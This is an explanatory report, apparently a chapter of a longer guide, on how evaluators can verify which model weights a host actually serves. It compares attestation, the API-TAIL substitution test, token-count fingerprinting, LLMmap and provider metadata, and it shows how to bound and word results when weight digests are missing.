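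### Hardware attestation

The evaluator needs the host's cooperation to get stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects the program and data inside it from outside changes, including changes by the machine's operator. Some recent Nvidia GPUs support such environments. The hardware can sign a report containing measurements, essentially digests, of the software and weights the host loaded. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved ones. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a design that also signs each response with a key tied to the report, so the evaluator can link the response to the configuration measured in the report.

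Attestation would thus let evaluators compare digests for hosted models, as they already do for local ones. It could detect a quantized copy even if the copy answered every test prompt identically to the original. It could also detect partial substitution if the evaluator requires a valid signature for every response, because the substitute would produce a different report.

The slowdown seems acceptable. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B in vLLM on one H100 with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, about 3 percent. With one request at a time, it fell from 117 to 99, about 15 percent. The first token also took between 9 and 16 percent longer to arrive.

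Adoption is a bigger problem. The host has to install suitable hardware and offer attestation reports, and evaluators need published measurements for both the engine and the weights. A report that covers only the program that loads the weights does not verify the weights. Evaluators must also trust the hardware manufacturer, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation gives no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation system.

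In theory, a host could use a zero-knowledge proof instead of trusted hardware to prove that a model with a particular digest produced the output, without revealing the weights. Such proofs are still far too slow for large language models. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction of a small image model.

### Separating substitution from ordinary serving differences

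Without attestation, evaluators need a test that tolerates legitimate differences between hosts. A host can run the right model with a different temperature, a repetition penalty or a default system prompt, and a comparison with one reference setup may flag all of these. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these settings from model substitution with *API-TAIL*, a method developed at TokenRhythm Technologies. They reasoned that a setting makes the whole batch of responses more or less predictable, whereas a substitute model adds individual responses that the approved model would be unlikely to write.

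The auditor sends the host 200 different prompts and collects one response to each. The approved model then runs locally on the returned text and calculates how surprising each token is, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability. The score of a response is

z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

Here s is the token's surprise at temperature T, H is the average surprise if the token had been sampled from the approved model, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. The sums run over the tokens in the response. Suppose tokens sampled from the approved model would have a total surprise of 30 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and the returned text has a total of 51. Its score is (51 − 30) / 6 = 3.5.

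The auditor doesn't know the host's temperature, so the method tries values from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one that brings the batch's total score closest to zero. It then counts the responses that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a limit. To set the limit, Mei and colleagues generated responses locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, found the 95th percentile of the count in simulated honest audits for each configuration, and used the highest of these percentiles. The limits were between five and eight responses out of 200.

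This avoids part of the problem with the MMD, because the expected number of substituted responses grows in proportion to the substitution rate r instead of r². At 10 percent substitution, about 20 of the 200 responses come from the other model. They may barely change the batch's average, but if responses from the claimed model rarely score above 3, eight or nine scores above 3 are enough to raise an alarm.

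Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it that they considered honest, using two kinds of request. One limited responses to 30 tokens at temperature 0.5, and the other allowed up to 400 tokens with the host's default settings. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9 percent. The next table shows how often the method detected 10 percent substitution with 200 requests.

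| Claimed model | Substitute | Short responses | Long responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
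| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and used two to eight minutes of GPU time. In the same study, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing detected none of the 10 percent substitutions on short responses, and a separate check with ten responses per prompt detected no substitutions even at 25 percent. Both tests had to tolerate many legitimate configurations, which raises the detection threshold, and the r² rule predicts a weak signal at these sample sizes anyway.

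The two rows for Qwen3.6-27B have the same model name but different results. With long responses, the method usually detected this older release when it came from another provider but never when it came from the developer's platform. Even at 25 percent substitution, it detected the developer-hosted version only 7 percent of the time. The results must therefore depend partly on how each provider serves the model.

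A pass is stronger evidence against substitution for some versions of the substitute model than for others. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a host is replacing a tenth of its long responses with Qwen3.6-27B. A pass lowers that chance to about 3 percent if the substitute behaves like the other provider's version, but leaves it at 10 percent if the substitute behaves like the developer's version.

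The false-alarm rates also depend on whether the 26 endpoints classified as honest really were. Mei and colleagues classified them from their metadata, documentation and a short test of whether they obeyed the temperature setting, without checking the weights. If one of the 26 was secretly substituting models and was not flagged, the study would have counted that as a correct pass.

The audits treat eight-bit and four-bit copies as legitimate, which is a further problem for evaluators who need the released weights. The three Qwen endpoints that served four-bit weights were flagged in at most 0.3 percent of audits. Kadadekar and Kaya found that such copies can have different refusal rates from the originals. Conversely, an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt was flagged in 79 percent of audits with short responses and 99 percent with long ones, though nothing suggests that it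 had replaced the model.

### What token counts reveal

*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) investigated a model called Ox Alpha using the prompt token counts that hosts report for billing. Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 without its developer's name.

Different tokenizers divide the same text differently, so they produce different counts. The reported count also includes any hidden system prompt. If two endpoints share a tokenizer, the hidden text should add a fixed number of tokens at each, and the difference between their counts should stay the same for every prompt:

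(h₁ + n) − (h₂ + n) = h₁ − h₂.

Here h₁ and h₂ are the lengths of the hidden text at the two endpoints, and n is the length of the visible prompt. If one endpoint has 80 hidden tokens and the other has 5, their counts differ by 75 whether the prompt is ten tokens long (90 and 15) or a thousand (1,080 and 1,005).

Xi compared Ox Alpha with other models on 20 prompts, including long passages in Chinese and English. These are the results for five of them:

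| Compared with Ox Alpha | Difference on short prompts | Difference on all prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| step-3.7-flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| kimi-k3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

On short prompts alone, step-3.7-flash would have looked like a perfect match. Longer prompts ruled it out and left two candidates, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but couldn't distinguish between them. Xi then compared Ox Alpha's advertised features with those of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalog. Six had the same context window and maximum output length, and the remaining features pointed to the GLM-5.3 line.

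On 26 August, Zhipu revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had correctly predicted the family and version line but not the Flash variant, which has a new architecture but the same tokenizer. This is one success, and Xi acknowledges that nobody deposited a timestamped prediction before the announcement. The claim relies on measurement files dated 23 August.

Evaluators of open-weight models can use the idea more directly, since they can run the approved tokenizer themselves and compare its token counts with the host's. If the host's count exceeds the local count by a varying amount, the tokenizer, the hidden text or the reporting must differ. A constant difference rules out much less. Models of different sizes in one family often share a tokenizer, and quantization doesn't change it, so the test would miss the cheapest and most likely substitutions.

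A host can also falsify the token counts. In a controlled experiment, Xi served a Kimi model with counts altered to match a GLM model, and it passed the token test as GLM. Only the model's answers about its own identity revealed the substitution.

### Why two methods can disagree

Zhang and colleagues used two identity tests on 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three resellers. The first, LLMmap, is a fingerprinting tool that sends specially written questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. It matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model but were unusually far from its official version. The second test, Model Equality Testing, used the official service as the reference.

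In the paper's summary, the two methods agree on 21 of the 24 endpoints. Two of the three disagreements involve Gemini 2.5 Flash. At two of the three resellers, LLMmap identified the model correctly, with distances in the normal range, but Model Equality Testing found differences on both safety benchmarks. Accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37 percent at all three resellers, compared with 83.8 percent at the official service.

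Both tests could be right, because LLMmap picks the most similar known model, while Model Equality Testing checks for any difference in the responses to a particular set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but haven't confirmed, that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced. The model would then keep the style that LLMmap uses to identify it but give different answers to hard questions.

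In the third disagreement, the two methods' results were reversed. At one reseller, LLMmap identified Gemini 2.0 Flash as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Model Equality Testing found a difference on GPQA but not on AIME, and the paper's summary doesn't count this endpoint as failing that test. The outcome can therefore depend on the prompts and on how an auditor combines several results. An endpoint may also pass only because the sample was too small to distinguish two similar models.

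To estimate error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the first three in 3 percent of trials and missed the substitutions in 5 percent. Model Equality Testing had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.67 percent, but missed 18.67 percent of substitutions. The substitutions copied ones that LLMmap had flagged in the main audit, so these rates may not apply to a model missing from LLMmap's database.

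LLMmap matched two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a much weaker model, yet their accuracy on AIME 2025 was only 2 to 8 points below that of the official GPT-5. GLM-4-9B seems very unlikely to come that close. The endpoints may have served some other model, with LLMmap returning the closest model in its reference set. The result therefore isn't good evidence that they served GLM-4-9B, although their identity would still be in doubt.

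### What provider metadata shows

A provider could avoid some of this guesswork by labeling each response with the backend that produced it. OpenAI's "system_fingerprint" field was meant to do that, and its documentation advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the backend had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field was stable enough to serve as a reference, collecting 69,600 values between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent 11,600 requests to each of six model names from one account, using the same prompt and seed at temperature zero.

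| Model name | Share of the most common value | Different values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the dated names, which researchers often treat as fixed versions, had dozens of values. For the most stable name, two randomly chosen responses would have different values at least 81 percent of the time. An evaluator who stopped a run whenever the value changed would have to stop soon after starting.

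The measurements don't show that OpenAI changed the weights 223 times, because OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the field covers, and a new value could reflect different hardware or serving software. The names gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 values, which fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name pointed to the August version. The May and November versions shared no values with any other name. Saved values might therefore help to tell two releases apart if the provider reports them honestly.

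OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface. The models tested were also closed, so the results don't measure how hosts of open-weight models label their backends.

Response times are even harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more than twice as much as at the official service for 35 percent of the endpoint-benchmark pairs they measured. Switching between models could cause this, but so could a busy server or retries after errors.

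### Choosing a method

An output test doesn't produce a hash of the weights, so passing one does not establish which weights the host is serving. A failure is evidence that the service differs from the reference, but the evaluator needs other information to tell whether the weights, the settings or the engine changed. The right method depends on what the evaluator suspects, and some methods require much more from the host than others.

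| Method | What the evaluator needs | What it can establish | What it can miss or confuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model its name | Text responses | Sometimes the family | Size, quantization and false identities |
| Text classifier | Thousands of labeled responses from each candidate | Which of several distinct models is most likely | Quantized copies |
| Model Equality Testing | Reference weights and repeated responses to each prompt | That responses differ from the reference's | Small or partial substitutions, and the cause of a difference |
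| Log-probabilities | Reference weights and a host that returns the values | Small differences in the model's predictions | Differences caused by engine or hardware |
| API-TAIL | Reference weights, about 200 responses and a set of legitimate configurations | That a batch contains unusually many atypical responses | Four-bit copies, some close relatives and added system prompts |
| Token counts | Honest counts and a reference tokenizer | That the tokenizer is inconsistent with the claimed family | Checkpoint, size within a family and quantization |
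| LLMmap | A database that includes the actual model | The most similar known model | Models missing from the database, and changed settings |
| Provider metadata | An honest provider and a documented field | Which backend the provider reports | False labels, and changes the field doesn't cover |
| Hardware attestation | A cooperating host, suitable hardware and approved measurements | That the measured files and software produced the response | Anything left out of the measurement, and compromised hardware |

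## What do published studies record, and what can they claim when the digest is unknown?

Readers of a finished paper can check only what the researchers wrote down and released, because they can't query the evaluator's server or send the host more test prompts.

### How often papers name the engine

Pape and colleagues found gaps of up to 16.6 points between engines, and they also surveyed how often researchers report the engine they used. They collected more than 35,000 papers accepted at five major machine learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025. They then used a keyword search and a language model to identify 9,018 papers in which the researchers had run open-weight text models themselves.

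Three quarters of these papers (6,761) linked to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 that didn't, 820 (36 percent) named an engine in the text, most often transformers (322 papers), followed by vLLM (150).

Most of the links (6,098) went directly to GitHub repositories. Pape and colleagues searched these for a file that specifies the software environment, such as a list of required packages or instructions for building a container.

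| What the GitHub repository contained | Repositories | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code and an environment file | 3,860 | 63.3% |
| Code but no environment file | 1,778 | 29.2% |
| No code (deleted, empty or only documentation) | 460 | 7.5% |

The paper describes the 3,860 as about 63 percent of "accessible" repositories, but that total includes the 460 with no code. Without them, the share is 68 percent.

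The abstract's conclusion that researchers rarely report the inference stack is somewhat stronger than the numbers support. Among papers without usable code, 1,000 of 2,717 (37 percent) named an engine. The results section doesn't give the share for papers with working repositories, which might be higher or lower.

None of these figures measures how many papers report a digest, and the survey's results would be the same whether that share was close to zero or fairly high. An environment file lists software packages, but the script usually downloads the weights separately, using the model's name. A repository can therefore pin every package to an exact version and still load whatever files are under that name on the day the script runs. Conversely, a paper could print the full digest of its weights in an appendix without naming an engine or releasing code, and it would fall in the lowest of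 the survey's four categories.

Evertz and colleagues' review of security papers comes closer because ambiguous model names are one of the faults it checks for, but even an unambiguous name doesn't show which files ran.

An engine's name is also much less useful without a version. Pape and colleagues found 200 inference engines in January 2026, 44 of which had gone six months without a change to their main code. A reader who has only the name of an abandoned engine may struggle to get any version of it running.

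### Before calling a digest missing

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether language models notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. All four judge models in the main experiment ran on hosted services, and the main text gives no weight digests. An appended case study on Indian rooftop-solar rules used three models in Ollama. The supplement gives the first twelve digits of each model's digest and refers readers to the analysis plan for the full values.

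A reader who searched only the main text would have wrongly called these digests missing, so the appendices, supplement, run logs and any saved manifests are worth checking too. If none of them gives a digest, the reader can conclude only that the paper and its released files don't include one. The researchers may still have recorded it privately.

Researchers who still have the model file can hash it after publication, but they should label the digest as reconstructed because the file may not be the one they tested. If they also saved outputs from a run at temperature zero, they can repeat some of the prompts with the same engine and hardware. Matching outputs would be some evidence that the file is the same.

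### What different records permit

Four other recent studies show how much the records vary. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested how small models respond to harmful requests written with emoji, altered spelling or encoded text. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had models drive simulated tractors and decide whether to spend fuel to avoid running over animals. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) studied whether advice helps an AI agent finish a task after a tool fails. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replaced the members of human discussion groups with language models and compared how often the human and model groups agreed.

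| Study | How the models ran | Identity record | What a reader can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues, case study | Three models in Ollama | Digests fixed in advance and checked on every machine | Retrieve the same files, while copies exist |
| Maddula | Five models in Ollama | Tags, with the quantization for four of them | Repeat the test approximately |
| Shao, main runs | DeepSeek models through an API | Requested names, returned name and system fingerprint | Treat the result as an observation of a service |
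| Brazilek and colleagues | Nine models through OpenRouter | Model names and router | Treat the result as an observation of a service |
| Gupta, main comparison | Three closed OpenAI models | Dated version names | Request the same version while OpenAI offers it |

Only the digests in the first row allow exact retrieval. Shah and colleagues ran two of the models on a laptop and the third in a cloud notebook. Checking the digest on each machine guarded against a tag that led to different files. They repeated part of the study with one model on the same machine after emptying its cache, and got identical findings on all 378 items. They didn't test whether another machine would give the same findings.

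Maddula and Shah both used the Ollama tag "llama3.1:8b". Shah's supplement gives a digest beginning 46e0c10c039e, while Maddula's paper and appendices give neither a digest nor the quantization for this model. The two studies may well have used the same package, but a reader can't confirm it.

The missing digests also leave Maddula's generation settings uncertain, because the study used the defaults in each model's Ollama configuration. If a tag later points to a package with different defaults, someone repeating the study could get different settings as well as different weights.

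This matters most for Mistral 7B, which produced 1,053 of the study's 1,232 harmful responses. Mistral AI has released several versions of that model, and the tag "mistral:7b" doesn't specify one. If someone downloads the tag today and gets a much lower rate of harmful responses, they won't know whether Maddula made an error or the tag now points to a different version.

Shao's record shows why researchers should save the model name a service returns as well as the one they requested. Shao requested "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", but both returned the name "deepseek-v4-flash" with the same system fingerprint, so Shao described them as two modes of one served model. Their simulated groups fully agreed in 86 and 96 percent of cases. A reader who saw only the requested names could have taken this for the same finding in two separate models. For evidence from another model family, Shao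 ran Qwen3-14B locally, and its groups fully agreed in 65.7 percent of cases.

The model name a provider returns, like its other metadata, can't identify the weight file. The same is true of the model names in HarvestBench, including those of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2. A later user can request the same names through OpenRouter but can't retrieve the system that Brazilek and colleagues tested.

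Good identity records don't make the rest of a study reliable, because a model digest can't reveal measurement problems. Shah and colleagues' rooftop-solar case study records digests that identify its models, but its scores depend on a faulty answer key. Human reviewers disagreed with the key's outcome on 18 of 60 candidate cases, so the researchers don't use the case study to support their main findings. In *BodhiPromptShield*, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) tested software that hides private details from AI agents. By two automated measures, the software appeared to leave private facts intact, but human annotators who didn't know which method had produced each text found that it often hid them.

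### Bounds when some responses are unverified

Sometimes a study has digests for most but not all of its responses. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests to a model. The digests confirm that 180 responses came from the approved weights, and 150 of those are refusals. The other 20 have no digest.

The refusal rate on the verified set is 150 / 180, or 83.3 percent. To say something about all 200 prompts, the evaluator has to consider how the approved weights would have responded to the other 20. They might have refused none of them or all of them. With k verified refusals, n verified responses and u unknown ones, the refusal rate for the whole set lies between

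k / (n + u) and (k + u) / (n + u).

Here the bounds are 150 / 200 and 170 / 200, or 75 and 85 percent. They differ by u / (n + u), the share of responses with unknown identity.

The 20 unverified responses can't narrow this range. If 18 of them were refusals, the evaluator could report that the system as served refused 168 of 200 requests, or 84 percent. But another model may have written those 18 refusals, so they aren't evidence about the approved weights.

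Whether the gap matters depends on the claim. If the study requires a refusal rate of at least 70 percent, the approved weights pass regardless of what happened on the other 20 prompts. If it requires 80 percent, the result is inconclusive, even though the refusal rate on the verified prompts is above 80 percent. A comparison can also be inconclusive. If a second model verifiably refused 160 of the same 200 requests (80 percent), the first could have refused more or fewer.

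The range from 75 to 85 percent covers only the uncertainty from the missing identities on these particular prompts, so it is not a confidence interval. To make a claim about similar prompts in general, the evaluator also has to allow for chance in which prompts the test included. Extending each end by the usual 95 percent margin of error gives a range of about 69 to 90 percent.

Gupta uses the same kind of bounds for agent runs whose outcomes are unknown, mostly because of infrastructure failures. The study planned 216 pairs of GPT-4.1 runs, each comparing advice with a neutral reminder. Among the 188 pairs with known outcomes, advice won three and lost one, an advantage of 1.06 percentage points. Depending on the outcomes of the other 28 pairs, the overall result could range from a 4.63-point disadvantage to an 11.11-point advantage, so Gupta calls the comparison inconclusive.

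If a study has no digests, n and k are zero and the bounds are 0 and 100 percent, so the responses place no limit on how often the approved weights would refuse. The study can still report them as results for the system that produced them.

### Why excluding responses can bias the result

Excluding the 20 unverified responses gives a refusal rate of 83.3 percent. That is a fair estimate for the full set if the missing digests are unrelated to the prompts and the answers, but often they are related. For example, a digest query might time out when the server is busy, which is more likely during a long answer. Detailed harmful answers are usually longer than refusals, so the excluded prompts would then include more of the ones that the model complies with. If the approved weights would have refused only 5 of the 20, the correct rate for all 200 prompts is 155 / 200, or 77.5 percent, and excluding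 the 20 would overstate it by almost six points.

The order of the prompts can cause the same problem. If an update replaces the model partway through a test that goes topic by topic, the verified set may contain every question about fraud and none about weapons. Shuffling the prompts before the run will likely give both sets a similar mix of topics, but rerunning the missing prompts with verified weights is better.

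Maddula's study has an example of a gap that was far from random, though generation settings caused it, not missing digests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b returned 490 empty outputs to 2,100 prompts, all in a part of the run with different settings. The empty outputs included those for all 300 prompts encoded in Base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. When Maddula reran 46 prompts from that part without a length limit, none of the outputs was empty.

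If Maddula had dropped the empty outputs, the model's rate of harmful responses would have been 11 out of 1,610, or 0.7 percent, with no information about Base64 prompts. Applying the same bounds to all 2,100 prompts gives a range of 0.5 to 23.9 percent. Maddula left the model out of the main analysis and reported its results separately.

Brazilek and colleagues had a similar problem with Claude Opus 5, which gave no answer in 26.5 percent of its encounters because of a content filter. These encounters probably weren't a random sample, because the filter reacts to content. HarvestBench requires a model to answer at least 98 percent of prompts in the right format, so Brazilek and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 5 from the results. Evaluators could set a similar limit for missing digests.

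### Why more samples don't remove a backend effect

Collecting more responses reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a difference that affects every response in the same direction. Suppose the approved weights would refuse 80 percent of requests under the approved backend. The served backend adds an extra token to each prompt, which lowers the refusal rate to 75 percent. If p is the rate the evaluator wants to know, q is the rate under the served backend and n is the number of independent prompts, the average squared error of the result is

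(q − p)² + q(1 − q) / n.

The second part shrinks as n grows, but the first stays at 0.05² however many prompts the evaluator sends. The table shows a typical 95 percent confidence interval at three sample sizes.

| Prompts | Typical interval for the refusal rate | Does it contain the correct 80%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 69.0% to 81.0% | Yes |
| 2,000 | 73.1% to 76.9% | No |
| 20,000 | 74.4% to 75.6% | No |

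A larger sample gives a more precise estimate for whatever was sampled, even if that isn't what the study set out to measure. If the weight file is unidentified, 20,000 responses from it give an accurate refusal rate for that file only. Similarly, Shao's 1,800 simulated discussions all came from one served model, so they provide a lot of evidence about that model on this task but can't show how other models behave.

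Evaluators can find out how much the backend matters only by changing it. Pape and colleagues recommend that leaderboards run models on both a reference implementation and a faster engine where feasible, and publish the difference. Testing two engines doesn't cover the full range of possible scores, but if their scores differed by five points, readers would have reason not to trust a two-point lead. Researchers who can't run a second backend should name the one they used and limit their claim to it.

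### Claims that depend less on the digest

An unknown digest weakens some findings more than others. Maddula reports that Mistral 7B gave harmful help for 91 percent of plain-text requests. This result depends heavily on which files ran if it is taken as a claim about a particular Mistral release.

The study's comparison between ways of writing a request depends less on knowing the exact packages. Across the five models, harmful responses fell from 22.87 percent for plain text to 0.13 percent for Base64, while failures to understand the request rose from 0.27 to 65.60 percent. Each model used the same tag and settings for both versions. If the tags pointed to the same packages throughout, the comparison is valid for those packages, even though nobody can identify them exactly.

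The result may not hold for the developers' original weights. Maddula notes that all the recorded quantizations were four-bit, which may explain part of the failure to understand altered text. The comparison also assumes that no package changed between running the plain and encoded prompts. Alternating the two would have made that assumption safer.

A claim that something happened at least once needs even less information about the model. If a service sold as "Llama 3.1 8B" produces working malware, that service can produce it, whatever weights it runs. The researcher can warn the service's users without knowing the digest, but can't yet attribute the malware to Meta's release.

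### A model reporting entry

The next table is an invented entry for the test with 200 harmful requests. A real entry would give the digests in full.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model requested | registry.ollama.ai/library/llama3.1:8b |
| Manifest | SHA-256, all 64 digits, with a copy of the manifest in the repository |
| Weights | SHA-256, all 64 digits; Q4_K_M |
| Engine and hardware | Ollama 0.40.17, one Nvidia L40S, driver version |
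| Prompt and settings | Packaged template; temperature 0; repetition penalty 1.0; at most 1,024 new tokens |
| Dates | 1–2 December 2026 |
| Identity checks | Before and after each response |
| Outcomes | 180 matches, 0 mismatches, 20 unknown because the digest query timed out |
| Result | 150 of 180 verified responses were refusals (83.3%); bounds for all 200 prompts, 75–85% |
| Evidence | Location of the run manifest and the log of individual responses |

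For a hosted model, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, all request settings and any revision or fingerprint the service returns. For a router, they also recommend reporting the routing rules, the host and model that answered each request where available, and whether the router could retry a request or fall back on another host. If neither the route nor the model revision can be fixed, they say researchers should describe the result as time-dependent.

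### Wording a claim when the digest is unknown

The note "digest not recorded" is accurate, but readers may not realize what it implies. Shah and colleagues' main experiment provides some indirect evidence about this. They gave language models an answer that cited an outdated internet standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. In some versions, the models also saw a record that did not mention the replacement. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each model caught.

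| Model | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The models missed far more outdated citations when the record read "no replacement recorded", which was true, than when they had no record. An explicit warning reversed most of this increase for three of the four models, but it also led some models to flag too many valid standards. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that were still valid, compared with none when the record read "in force".

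Human readers of an evaluation may react differently, and a missing digest is not the same as an outdated standard. Still, it seems sensible to state the consequence of the gap next to the result. For a model that the researchers ran locally, they could write:

> We tested the package that Ollama's tag "llama3.1:8b" pointed to on our machine on 1 December 2026. It refused 168 of 200 harmful requests (84 percent). We did not record its digest, so we cannot show which weights it contained, and a later download may differ.

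For a hosted model, the claim should name the service:

> On 1 and 2 December 2026, the endpoint that Host X sold as "Llama 3.1 8B" refused 168 of 200 harmful requests. Host X does not provide a verifiable weight digest. This result describes the service on those dates and may not apply to Meta's released weights or to other hosts.

A comparison needs similar care:

> Endpoint A refused more requests than endpoint B in our test. We could not verify the weights or backend of either endpoint, so we do not attribute the difference to the named models.

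The abstract should be just as careful, since many people will read nothing else. "Llama 3.1 8B refuses 84 percent of harmful requests" would turn an observation of one package or service into a claim about Meta's release. The evidence supports the slightly longer sentence "A hosted endpoint sold as Llama 3.1 8B refused 84 percent of our test requests."
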